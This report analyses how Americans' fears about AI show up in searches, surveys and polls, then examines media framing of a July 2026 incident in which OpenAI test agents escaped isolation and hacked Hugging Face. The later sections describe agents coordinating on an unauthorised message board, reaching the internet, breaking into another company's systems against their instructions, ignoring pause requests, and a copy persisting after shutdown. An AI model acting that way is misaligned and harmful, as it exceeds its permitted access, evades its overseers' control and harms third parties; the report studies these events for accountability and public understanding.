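"Will AI take over the world" came second, with roughly 90,000 searches a year, a little over a third as many. "Will AI take my job" drew a little under 20,000, just over a fifth of the number for second place. Even the expert term "superintelligence" drew more than the question about jobs, with 45,600, though some of those searches may have been for Trump's new name for AI or for one of the companies that use the word.

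Americans search for the takeover question almost five times as often as the jobs question, but the gap may reflect how they phrase their worries rather than how much they worry. "Take over the world" is a stock phrase from films and comics, so people who wonder about it tend to type the same words. People who worry about work use many different searches, such as "will AI replace accountants", "jobs safe from AI" and "AI layoffs". Twenty such phrases with 3,500 searches each would add 70,000 to the total for jobs and bring it level with the takeover question. The takeover question has variants too, such as "will robots take over", so a fair comparison would have to add up both groups.

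Some people who worry about their jobs search for terms that don't mention AI or job loss. According to The Citizen's *Google Search no longer passive* (2026), Google reported growing interest in interview preparation, CV tips and AI skills in South Africa in March and April 2026, and attributed it partly to workers' fears about automation. That explanation is plausible, but people also look for CV tips when they want a better job. Researchers will therefore overestimate worry about AI if they count all these searches and underestimate it if they count none.

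A more basic problem with the ranking of states is that its top ten are the ten least populous states, in order of population from smallest to largest. Wyoming came first, with 4,681 searches a year per 100,000 residents, followed by Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Rhode Island, Montana, Maine and New Hampshire.

| State | Population (approx.) | Searches per 100,000 | Searches a year (approx.) |
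|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | 590,000 | 4,681 | 27,000 |
| Vermont | 650,000 | 4,292 | 28,000 |
| Alaska | 740,000 | 3,600 | 27,000 |
| North Dakota | 800,000 | 3,466 | 28,000 |
| South Dakota | 930,000 | 3,113 | 29,000 |

The five states have almost the same number of searches, although South Dakota has over 50% more people than Wyoming. When the counts are equal, dividing by population ranks the smallest state first. The counts are probably this close because Keyword Planner, which rounds its estimates, gave many of the rarer phrases the same low figure in each of these states.

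The totals for the larger states also look doubtful. New York and Texas both have 308,400 searches, although Texas has about 12 million more people. California has 464,400. Together with Wyoming and Vermont, these three states alone add up to about 1.136 million searches, more than the national total. Either the national total is too low or the state totals are too high, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

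Other Keyword Planner studies support the suspicion that low counts are to blame. Syracuse New Times' *New York Ranks #7 Among U.S. States Exploring Generative Engine Optimization* reports a ranking of states by searches for ten phrases about getting noticed by AI search tools, compiled by the search marketing company SeoProfy. Vermont came first with 90 searches a month. New Hampshire had the same number but more than twice as many people, and came twelfth. By contrast, New York and California led when the design company Superside studied far more common searches, for AI image, video and other creative tools. FOSS Force's *Survey Says! AI Images and Video Lead AI Creative Searches* (2026) gives New York's total as 755,490 a month.

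Brookings' 2018 list is similarly odd. Monroe, Louisiana, had the highest search interest in AI of any metropolitan area, ahead of Erie, Pennsylvania, while San Francisco came fifth. Trends and Keyword Planner work differently, but in both a small place can top a list with very few searches.

### Why other studies put jobs or privacy first

A British study also used Keyword Planner but ranked jobs first. Vendo Digital, a marketing agency, published the findings in The Independent as sponsored content titled *The UK’s most searched fears about AI, revealed by new search data*. The agency sorted a year of searches into themes. Its jobs theme included "will AI take my job", "AI job losses", "AI replacing jobs" and questions about whether AI can replace lawyers, teachers and other workers.

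Grouping the phrases solves the problem that lowered the ranking of jobs in the American study, but the result then depends on how many phrases go into each group. The profession-specific searches alone add many phrases to the jobs theme, and grouping a dozen versions of the takeover question into a separate theme could have put a different theme first. Vendo published no totals for its themes. Its only figure for jobs was that people in the UK search for "will AI take my job" hundreds of times a month, which is not many in a country of nearly 70 million.

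In the United States, a study by Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, and nexos.ai, which sells software for managing AI at work, ranked privacy and regulation above jobs among AI concerns for most of 2025. Search interest in AI and job losses rose by 233 per cent in the week of 19 October, when rumours spread of large layoffs at Amazon, according to PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication. The ranking suits nexos.ai commercially because its customers want to control what happens to their data, but it may still be accurate.

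The timing of the rise in interest in regulation and privacy is a better reason for doubt. Between the weeks of 25 May and 22 June, interest in AI regulation rose by 256 per cent and in data and privacy by 325 per cent. Cybernews and nexos.ai suggest several causes, including a new Texas law on AI and a campaign by state lawmakers against a ban on state regulation. But the unexplained jump in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" came on 5 June, during the same period. If the study relied on Google Trends, the same anomaly could have inflated its figures too.

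PropertyCasualty360 describes the results as the concerns of "U.S. workers", but search data don't show whether the people searching have jobs or are worried. For example, a company lawyer checking the new Texas rules would have counted as a worker worried about regulation.

### Questions in people's own words

Questions that readers send to newspapers reveal more about why people ask than search phrases do. In late September 2026, Guardian reporters answered readers' questions about AI in a session that Formosa Deportiva reposted. One reader, Pottys99, asked, "In realistic terms how would artificial intelligence actually kill me?" The reader wondered about nuclear war, the breakdown of society or a virus, and said it all sounded "too wooly to really take seriously".

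Pottys99, a Guardian reader, was sceptical and wanted to know the steps that lead from a computer program to a death, but on Google this question would have looked like fear. A writer in The American Conservative, also a sceptic, put almost the same question to an AI system, so it would not have shown up in Google Trends. Another Guardian reader, Merrth, asked whether an AI that had wiped out humanity could keep running with no robots able to maintain its power supply.

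Other readers doubted the warnings or the people behind them. Seaspray asked whether talk of an apocalypse was a way to prepare the public for a crash in AI shares, and TooTrueMate asked what the promised benefits were. Tigon20 asked whether AI could still be "truly controlled" or whether someone would always be able to advance it, whatever governments and companies did. The reporter took this as asking whether regulation could stop a superintelligence that destroys humanity, but Tigon20 had not mentioned superintelligence and may have meant control over the industry rather than over a machine.

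Nearly 1,000 people sent questions to a similar session at the New York Times, according to the Greek news site Enikos' *Θα μας «σκοτώσει» η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη;*. They asked about human extinction, jobs, how much water data centres use, and whether ChatGPT could get into their phones and reach their bank accounts. Editors choose which questions to print, and people who write to newspapers are not typical of the public. The sessions also took place in a month when extinction was in the headlines, so they don't show how often people think about it at other times.

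One person can hold several of these concerns at once. Michael Smallberg of San Diego wrote one of the letters in the Los Angeles Times' *AI isn’t the only danger to humanity that companies should rein in* (2026). Smallberg thought AI unlikely to kill everyone within a decade but said that it "is already killing some of us right now", citing chatbots that encourage suicide and pollution from data centres. Smallberg also called for companies to face civil and criminal liability. A chart of searches would show "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" as separate lines, although this one letter covered all three subjects.

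## Do surveys show the same worries as searches?

Americans type "will AI take over the world" into Google almost five times as often as "will AI take my job". But when researchers ask them to write down what they fear about AI, jobs come first by a wide margin and loss of control comes fourth. When a pollster reads out either danger, most people say it worries them, but few rank AI near the top when comparing it with other problems.

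### Fears in people's own words

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 330 Americans recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The sample roughly matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants rated their fear of AI and their hope for it from 0 to 10, then wrote down what they feared and hoped for. The researchers sorted these answers into themes.

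Reduced employment came up 144 times, irresponsible use of AI by businesses or countries 66 times, misinformation 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. Even if the last two count as fears of a takeover, jobs came up more than twice as often as both combined. Extinction has no theme of its own, so either very few people wrote about it or the researchers counted it under uncontrollable AI.

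Sorting survey answers by theme removes an advantage that the takeover question has in search data. One participant feared that companies would prefer AI because it needs no health insurance or time off. That answer counts as a worry about jobs, even though it shares little wording with the search "will AI take my job".

Moreira and colleagues compared these answers with the views of the 100 people on Time magazine's 2023 list of influential figures in AI, whom they call influencers. In their abstract, they contrast a public that fears AI getting out of control with influencers who emphasise regulation, but their counts show a less clear-cut difference. Jobs were the most common concern among influencers too, with 13 mentions, ahead of privacy with 12 and irresponsible use, which includes calls for regulation, with 11. Global conflict had 8.

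The two sets of answers are also hard to compare. The researchers asked the public directly about fears, but took the influencers' fears from Time's interviews, which were mostly about each person's work. An influencer who never mentioned extinction may not have been asked about it.

In a later part of the study, participants read the views of at least five influencers. They then imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose which goal in each pair they wished had been funded. "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" ranked sixth out of 40. People seem to take extinction seriously when they see it on a list but seldom bring it up themselves, although the influencers' views may have affected the participants' choices.

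### Expecting job losses without fearing them

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States "over the next 20 years". Seventy-one per cent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in August 2024, while 5 per cent expected more, 10 per cent expected little difference and 14 per cent were not sure. The seven-point rise is too large to explain by chance, since the margin of error in 2026 was 1.8 points.

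Pew asked about the whole country, and people worry much less about their own jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 per cent of employed adults were concerned that it could make their own job obsolete, according to eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*.

General concern about AI has not risen along with the expectation of job losses. Pew also asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned, the same share as in 2023. That share had jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release.

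The national total stayed steady, but concern rose in some age groups and fell in others. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 per cent.

Pew found a similar gap between expectation and worry abroad when it surveyed more than 42,000 people in 37 countries between February and mid-May 2026. In South Korea, 76 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to the Hungarian news site 444, and many expected inequality to grow, but people there were not especially worried about the spread of AI. In Hungary, half expected fewer jobs and more than a quarter didn't know. Across all the countries, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent,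 well below the US figure.

### How many people think AI could end humanity?

The share of Americans who express worry about AI ranges from about a quarter to three quarters, depending on the poll question. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported an early survey that YouGov carried out for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presented a survey by the magazine The Argument. Three more polls followed in autumn 2026: a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

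| Poll | Date | Respondents | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
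| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

About three quarters of Americans accept that AI *could* threaten humanity or are concerned that it could, while a third or fewer call extinction likely or the risk high. These answers are consistent, because a person can think a threat is possible without thinking it likely. The 2023 result shows that the large percentages in the autumn 2026 surveys were not new.

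In the Politico poll, 17 per cent chose the highest level of risk, 20 per cent a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A journalist could therefore report that 17, 37 or 63 per cent of Americans fear the end of humanity, depending on which answers are counted. Landymore (2026) counted all three in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but someone who thinks a risk is moderate is not necessarily terrified.

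Reports of the poll also disagree about what the top answer meant. The Blaze describes the 17 per cent as believing that AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", whereas Landymore describes them as almost certain that it "could", which means only that they firmly believe it is possible. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", although strictly, people who saw a very small risk also think it could.

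The choice of answers offered also affects the results of milder questions. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, so almost everyone took a side. A few weeks earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that only 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent a positive one, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other half were unsure or gave no answer. Many of them would presumably have picked a side if asked the ABC question.

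In the ABC poll, which used the same scale for every risk, 65 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Hacking ranked highest, at 73 per cent.

### Why AI ranks low among other problems

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships.

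Part of the explanation is that AI overlaps with the other problems people can name. A translator who is losing work to AI may name unemployment as the most important problem, and a parent whose child confides in a chatbot may name mental health. Neither answer counts as naming AI. Trippenbach and colleagues interpret the results similarly. Their interpretation is plausible, even though it suits their campaign.

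Overlap can't explain the result for extinction, which hardly belongs under any other heading. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI among their top two issues. Jain adds that 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and did put it there. So about 7 per cent of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI.

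This looks irrational if people who answered "likely" were making a considered forecast, but less so if many were agreeing with an idea they had heard, without a date in mind or any sense that their vote could affect it.

AI ranks much higher in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which asks how much each item on a list frightens people. In spring 2026, AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. AI replacing people at work was lower, but in the top 25. Chapman listed at least five fears about AI, which gave the subject several chances to reach the top ten. Respondents could also say that AI frightened them without giving up another fear, whereas voters in The Argument's poll could choose only two answers.

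Poll respondents also rate several goals as highly important. In the October AP-NORC poll, about equal shares of Americans gave that rating to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Most also gave it to economic growth and to limiting environmental harm. These ratings can't show which goal people would give up first.

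Suppose a plumber takes part in Pew's survey. Local offices are cutting staff, so the plumber answers that AI will mean "fewer jobs" nationally, even though chatbots won't replace plumbers any time soon. That evening, after seeing a news item about a runaway AI, the plumber takes ten seconds to search for "will AI take over the world". A week later, another pollster asks for the two most important issues, and the plumber names rent and health insurance because those bills arrive every month.

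The plumber's three responses are honest and consistent, and none is truer than the others. A party strategist who wants to know whether AI will decide votes should look at the ranking. A teacher planning a lesson would learn more from open answers, which show what people bring up unprompted. Searches show which words people use, and repeating a question with the same wording is useful for tracking a belief over time.

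### How far apart are experts and the public?

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public rated the same set of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI destroys many jobs". Each participant rated a random 15 statements on how likely the development was, how risky it was to them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be positive or negative overall.

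Participants answered on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. A likelihood score of −76 is therefore an average close to "will not happen", not the percentage of experts who rejected the statement.

| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Overall value: experts | Overall value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
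| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
| improves our health | +69 | +20 | +56 | +24 |
| Average of all 71 statements | +25 | +13 | −4 | −20 |

The experts were more convinced than the public that AI would destroy many jobs, but were close to neutral about whether that would be bad. The public leaned towards expecting a loss of control over AI, while the experts leaned against expecting it. An expert who tries to reassure people about both dangers in the same way would misrepresent one of them.

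The public gave AI destroying humanity a value score of −43, which is suspiciously mild because hardly anyone can think extinction is only moderately bad. This suggests that some people misread the scale or clicked through quickly, despite an attention check. Careless answers pull averages towards zero, so they could also have raised the public's likelihood score for extinction to −20. In that case, the real gap between the public and experts is smaller than it looks.

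Averaged over all the statements, the experts saw less personal risk than the public (+19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5). Brauner and colleagues describe the overall differences as generally small. The two groups largely agreed about which developments were better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value scores.

To see how each group weighed risk against benefit, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts a person's overall view of AI from that person's average risk and benefit ratings:

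experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

When perceived risk was ten points higher, value ratings were about 2 points lower among experts and 3.6 points lower among the public. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts and twice as much for the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does.

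That difference in weighting explains almost none of the gap in overall opinion. Putting the public's average ratings (+35 for risk and −5 for benefit) into the experts' equation gives about −20, the same value the public gave. The public thought less of AI than experts did because it saw more risk and less benefit, so telling people to weigh the two as experts do would not have changed the average.

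The difference in weighting also depends on the method. When Brauner and colleagues compared statements instead of people, experts and the public gave risk nearly the same weight (−0.48 and −0.50, respectively), and they differed mainly in that experts gave somewhat more weight to benefit.

The researchers recruited a convenience sample of experts through their own networks, published email addresses and referrals. Most of the experts worked in Germany, 93 of the 119 were men, and their median age was about 37. The public sample was about half women, with a median age of 51, so some of the gap may reflect age and sex instead of expertise. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so every expert score in the table except the overall average comes from about 25 people. The experts were AI academics in general, and a sample of AI safety researchers might well have given extinction a higher score.

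### Before and after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The surveys by Seismic, Chapman, The Argument and Pew came before this incident. The Politico, Reuters, ABC and AP-NORC polls came after it, as did Quinnipiac's second poll of the year. By then, Jacob Coxon had also left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. A change in opinion between the two periods therefore could not be attributed to the incident alone.

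Polls can show a change in opinion only when they repeat a question in the same words, and the repeated questions show very little change. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. The larger shift came earlier, with an 11-point rise between April 2025 and March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is having a negative impact rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but chance alone can easily produce a three-point difference in polls of this size.

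There is no such comparison for extinction. The Argument's poll, taken before the incident, found that 27 per cent of registered voters thought extinction was likely. The ABC poll, taken after it, found that 33 per cent of adults thought the risk was high. The six-point difference doesn't establish a rise, because the polls asked different questions of different groups.

The low rankings are the results most likely to be out of date, because the Seismic survey and The Argument's poll both came before the summer. Searches for "will AI kill us all?" jumped in September, which suggests that people were thinking about the subject more. Only a new ranking question could show whether it now competes with rent and health insurance as a concern.

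Even after the incident, the public worried more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News found the same order that month. Participants in the study by Moreira and colleagues had also named irresponsible use more often than uncontrollable AI, well before any agents escaped.

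## How did the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident become a "rogue AI" story?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits neither of Quinnipiac's two answers well. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack another company, but OpenAI had set them hacking exercises, reduced their safeguards and missed earlier signs of trouble. Writers describing the event had to choose who or what to name as the actor, and over the next four months they variously named a rogue model, a swarm, a secret civilisation and a careless company.

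### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test is made for agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task without a person approving each step. An agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI left off the filters that normally stop its public models from hacking, to see the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the open internet.

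The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared storage system, and some found a way onto the internet. Most of them already had the hidden code through a shortcut, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject a code obtained that way. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked. This could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got the code (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

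Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about it. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI did not realise that its own models had carried out the attack until 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials. It told the public the next day.

### How "rogue" got into the headlines

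Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face did not know whose system it was or that there had been a test, so it wrote of an unknown attacker and did not mention the test's conditions. The notice doesn't contain the word "rogue", but in the comments below it, one reader compared the attack to the plot of the second *Terminator* film and another compared it to the third.

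Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models". In its statement, the company disclosed that the models had been taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, in what it called a highly isolated environment. It promised stricter controls but did not say it had made a mistake, and its headline presented the two companies as partners dealing with a security incident. The word "rogue" does not appear in this statement either.

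News reports attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI anyway. On 22 July, the German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). A day later, Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that OpenAI had announced its models had "gone rogue". Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, collected more headlines from that week, including a headline with the claim that humanity was "no longer in control of its most awesome creation". According to Newport, the Associated Press joked that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned us.

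Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, was only partly right in thinking that the companies had supplied the "going rogue" framing and that reporters on deadline had repeated it. OpenAI did supply sentences that described what the models did without mentioning a mistake by anyone at OpenAI. But the word "rogue" seems to have come from the newsrooms, unless someone at OpenAI used it when talking to reporters.

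Some journalists emphasized OpenAI's role that same week. TechCrunch blamed "OpenAI's human mistake" in a headline cited by the blog post *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*. Booth (2026) made OpenAI the subject of the title of a Time magazine article, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. On 28 July, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that researchers had deliberately turned off the guardrails. According to The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, kept "rogue" in quotation marks and posted about flying to San Francisco for "a little chat" with the agent.

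### Retellings without the jargon

METR and OpenAI both published long reports on 26 August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days. Its report mostly describes the actions of "agents", which send messages, hand out work and attack Hugging Face. The report mentions the missing filters, the impossible tasks and an instruction to use only the specified weakness. It doesn't say who was at fault, because OpenAI's safeguards and response were outside the agreed scope. Anyone who reads only METR's report will therefore learn much more about the agents than about the managers.

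The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

OpenAI was more candid in its August account than in its July statement. It called the agents' actions "misaligned" and said no human had directed them, but also admitted that one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May and that its monitoring had not covered these tests.

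Few people will read reports of 91 and 38 pages, so others wrote shorter versions. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* opens with a series of shrinking numbers. According to the site, OpenAI was testing thousands of AIs on locked computers when 1,200 of the AIs "broke out", 700 hacked a company, 20 wondered whether it was wrong, 3 considered warning humans and none did. The site adds that if the 700 had been human, they would have committed several felonies. Readers need no training to follow this, but METR's figure of 1,200 is the number of agents that used a message board inside OpenAI's own systems, and they may not all have reached the internet. The opening lines also leave out that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had removed the filters against hacking.

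Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, promised the whole story in plain English and described three secret AI civilisations, each rising from the ashes of the last. "Civilisation" here stands for a message board and the agents using it. The word is short and familiar, but it doesn't translate anything in the reports. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that plain language can make an inaccurate account easier to read without correcting it.

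Politicians disagreed about whom to accuse. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) quotes a post by Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, saying that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack". METR's findings partly support each claim. The agent that started the board had a designated successor, which handed out a lot of work, but only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Another agent became an important coordinator of the attack itself. The "kamikaze" agents risked only their test scores, by running experiments likely to spoil their chance of passing, sometimes under pressure from other agents. Some of their runs crashed.

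Senator Josh Hawley and Alabama's attorney general, by contrast, treated OpenAI as the suspect. Hawley announced an investigation into the company for hacking, and the attorney general announced one into the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The case against "rogue"

In July, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an analysis saying that the models went rogue, but on 11 September it published another that attributed the Hugging Face breach to human decisions rather than rogue AI, as Higgins notes.

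Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, a column of 22 October, makes a similar argument with a story about a child on holiday. The child got an iPad onto the hotel Wi-Fi after working out that the password needed only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment, so the column asks why anyone says it of software. It calls the incident "OpenAI's hack" and repeats the Associated Press's September warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

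The comparison doesn't work very well. A guest's child using the guest Wi-Fi has done nothing wrong, whereas the agents used other people's credentials to enter a company's private systems. The column also says the child has "a ton of motivation", so it explains the software by comparing it to someone who wants things.

The most detailed criticism came on 3 November in Tech Policy Press, from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They list what OpenAI's staff did over 64 days:

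- On 26 May a team saw an agent using a message board and the internet, and did not shut anything down.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July another alarm revealed that agents had gained administrator rights over an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- On 20 July OpenAI confirmed that its models were behind the breach. It shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

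Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start from these decisions. If they start from why a model behaved as it did, the incident looks like a strange event that nobody could have foreseen, which would be a convenient defence for OpenAI. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) had made the related argument in July that self-serving hype would lead regulators to the wrong fixes.

| Version | Who or what acts | What it mentions about the test | Who is responsible |
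|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An autonomous AI agent system | Nothing, since the source was unknown | An unknown attacker |
| OpenAI, 21 July | A combination of OpenAI models | Hacking test, reduced safeguards, isolated environment | Not stated |
| Fatimah's headline, 22 July | A model that went rogue | Nothing | The model, by implication |
| *The Hugging Face Incident*, opening lines | 1,200 AIs that broke out | Locked computers without internet | The AIs, likened to human criminals |
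| METR, 26 August | About 1,200 agents | Missing filters, impossible tasks, a rule about method | Outside its remit |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Misaligned models and agents | Reduced safeguards, no monitoring | Partly OpenAI, for missed signs and gaps in safeguards |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 3 November | OpenAI's decision-makers | Loosened rules, alarms that did not stop the tests | OpenAI |

### A swarm of 1,200 agents, or one model run 1,200 times?

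In its notice, Hugging Face first used the word "swarm" to describe short-lived sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers) and automated actions. Within a week, Fortune (2026) had used it as a verb, writing that the AI "swarmed" Hugging Face's database in a plot "of its own creation". By the end of August, the word referred to the agents themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described a swarm of agents cheating on a test, and Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) described swarms "totaling 1,200 agents".

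A sceptic could describe the same events as one model run 1,200 times. Both descriptions can be nearly true because an agent is a single run of a model. Someone who opens 1,200 chats with the same chatbot has used one model, but each chat has its own history and can develop differently.

METR's figures support parts of both. Of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, about 95 per cent were runs of one internal research model and about 5 per cent were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, so "one model" is a fair approximation. But "run 1,200 times" suggests independent attempts, whereas these runs overlapped in time and affected one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judges that together they reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with far more time.

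The agents did coordinate, but "a swarm of 1,200" exaggerates how united they were. The figure is a total for 8 to 13 July, and agents joined and dropped out throughout. About 500 of them did not take part in the attack. The rest got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes refused to continue. According to OpenAI, some agents called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective" in their messages. This is weak evidence of unity, since a model trained on human writing will use the words people use for many agents working together.

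Both phrases also omit the total number of agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in that round of tests. If that means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that used the board were at most 6 per cent of them. A careful writer might say that about 1,200 separate runs, nearly all of one OpenAI model, used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Some accounts also attach the figure of 1,200 agents to the wrong dates. Semafor says the 1,200 agents gained control of systems at both companies, but METR's count stops on 13 July and its investigation did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Nguyen and colleagues date the 1,200 agents and their 70,000 messages to 27 June, which is too early. OpenAI wiped the earlier board when it rebuilt the storage system in early July, and METR counted the users of the new one.

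### Disputes about facts

METR's findings contradict Jamie Bartlett's claim in The Observer, reported in The Week's *Rogue AI*, that the models had not gone rogue but had single-mindedly performed the task they were given. The instructions allowed only one method, and agents repeatedly wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, then did it anyway. A few agents wrote similar text and stopped. These findings describe what the agents wrote and did, so they hold whether or not a machine "knows" anything.

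Higgins makes a bigger mistake in saying that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. It thinks they coordinated anyway because it had trained models to collaborate on other tasks, which would be a human cause but not an instruction.

Critics have good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack, and most of it comes from OpenAI. In tests after the incident, running the model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitor after studying the incident. Outside experts had suspected weak precautions from the start. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher,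 told Straight Arrow in the first week that OpenAI was reducing guardrails and not watching closely enough, and a researcher quoted by Scientific American thought that the test was neither well sealed off nor well monitored. OpenAI's August account supports their criticism of the monitoring.

Georgetown researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer said that "the front door was left open." The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* makes clear that he was talking about accounts on other services that the agents also reached, so the remark is less damning than it sounds. To get into Hugging Face, the agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws.

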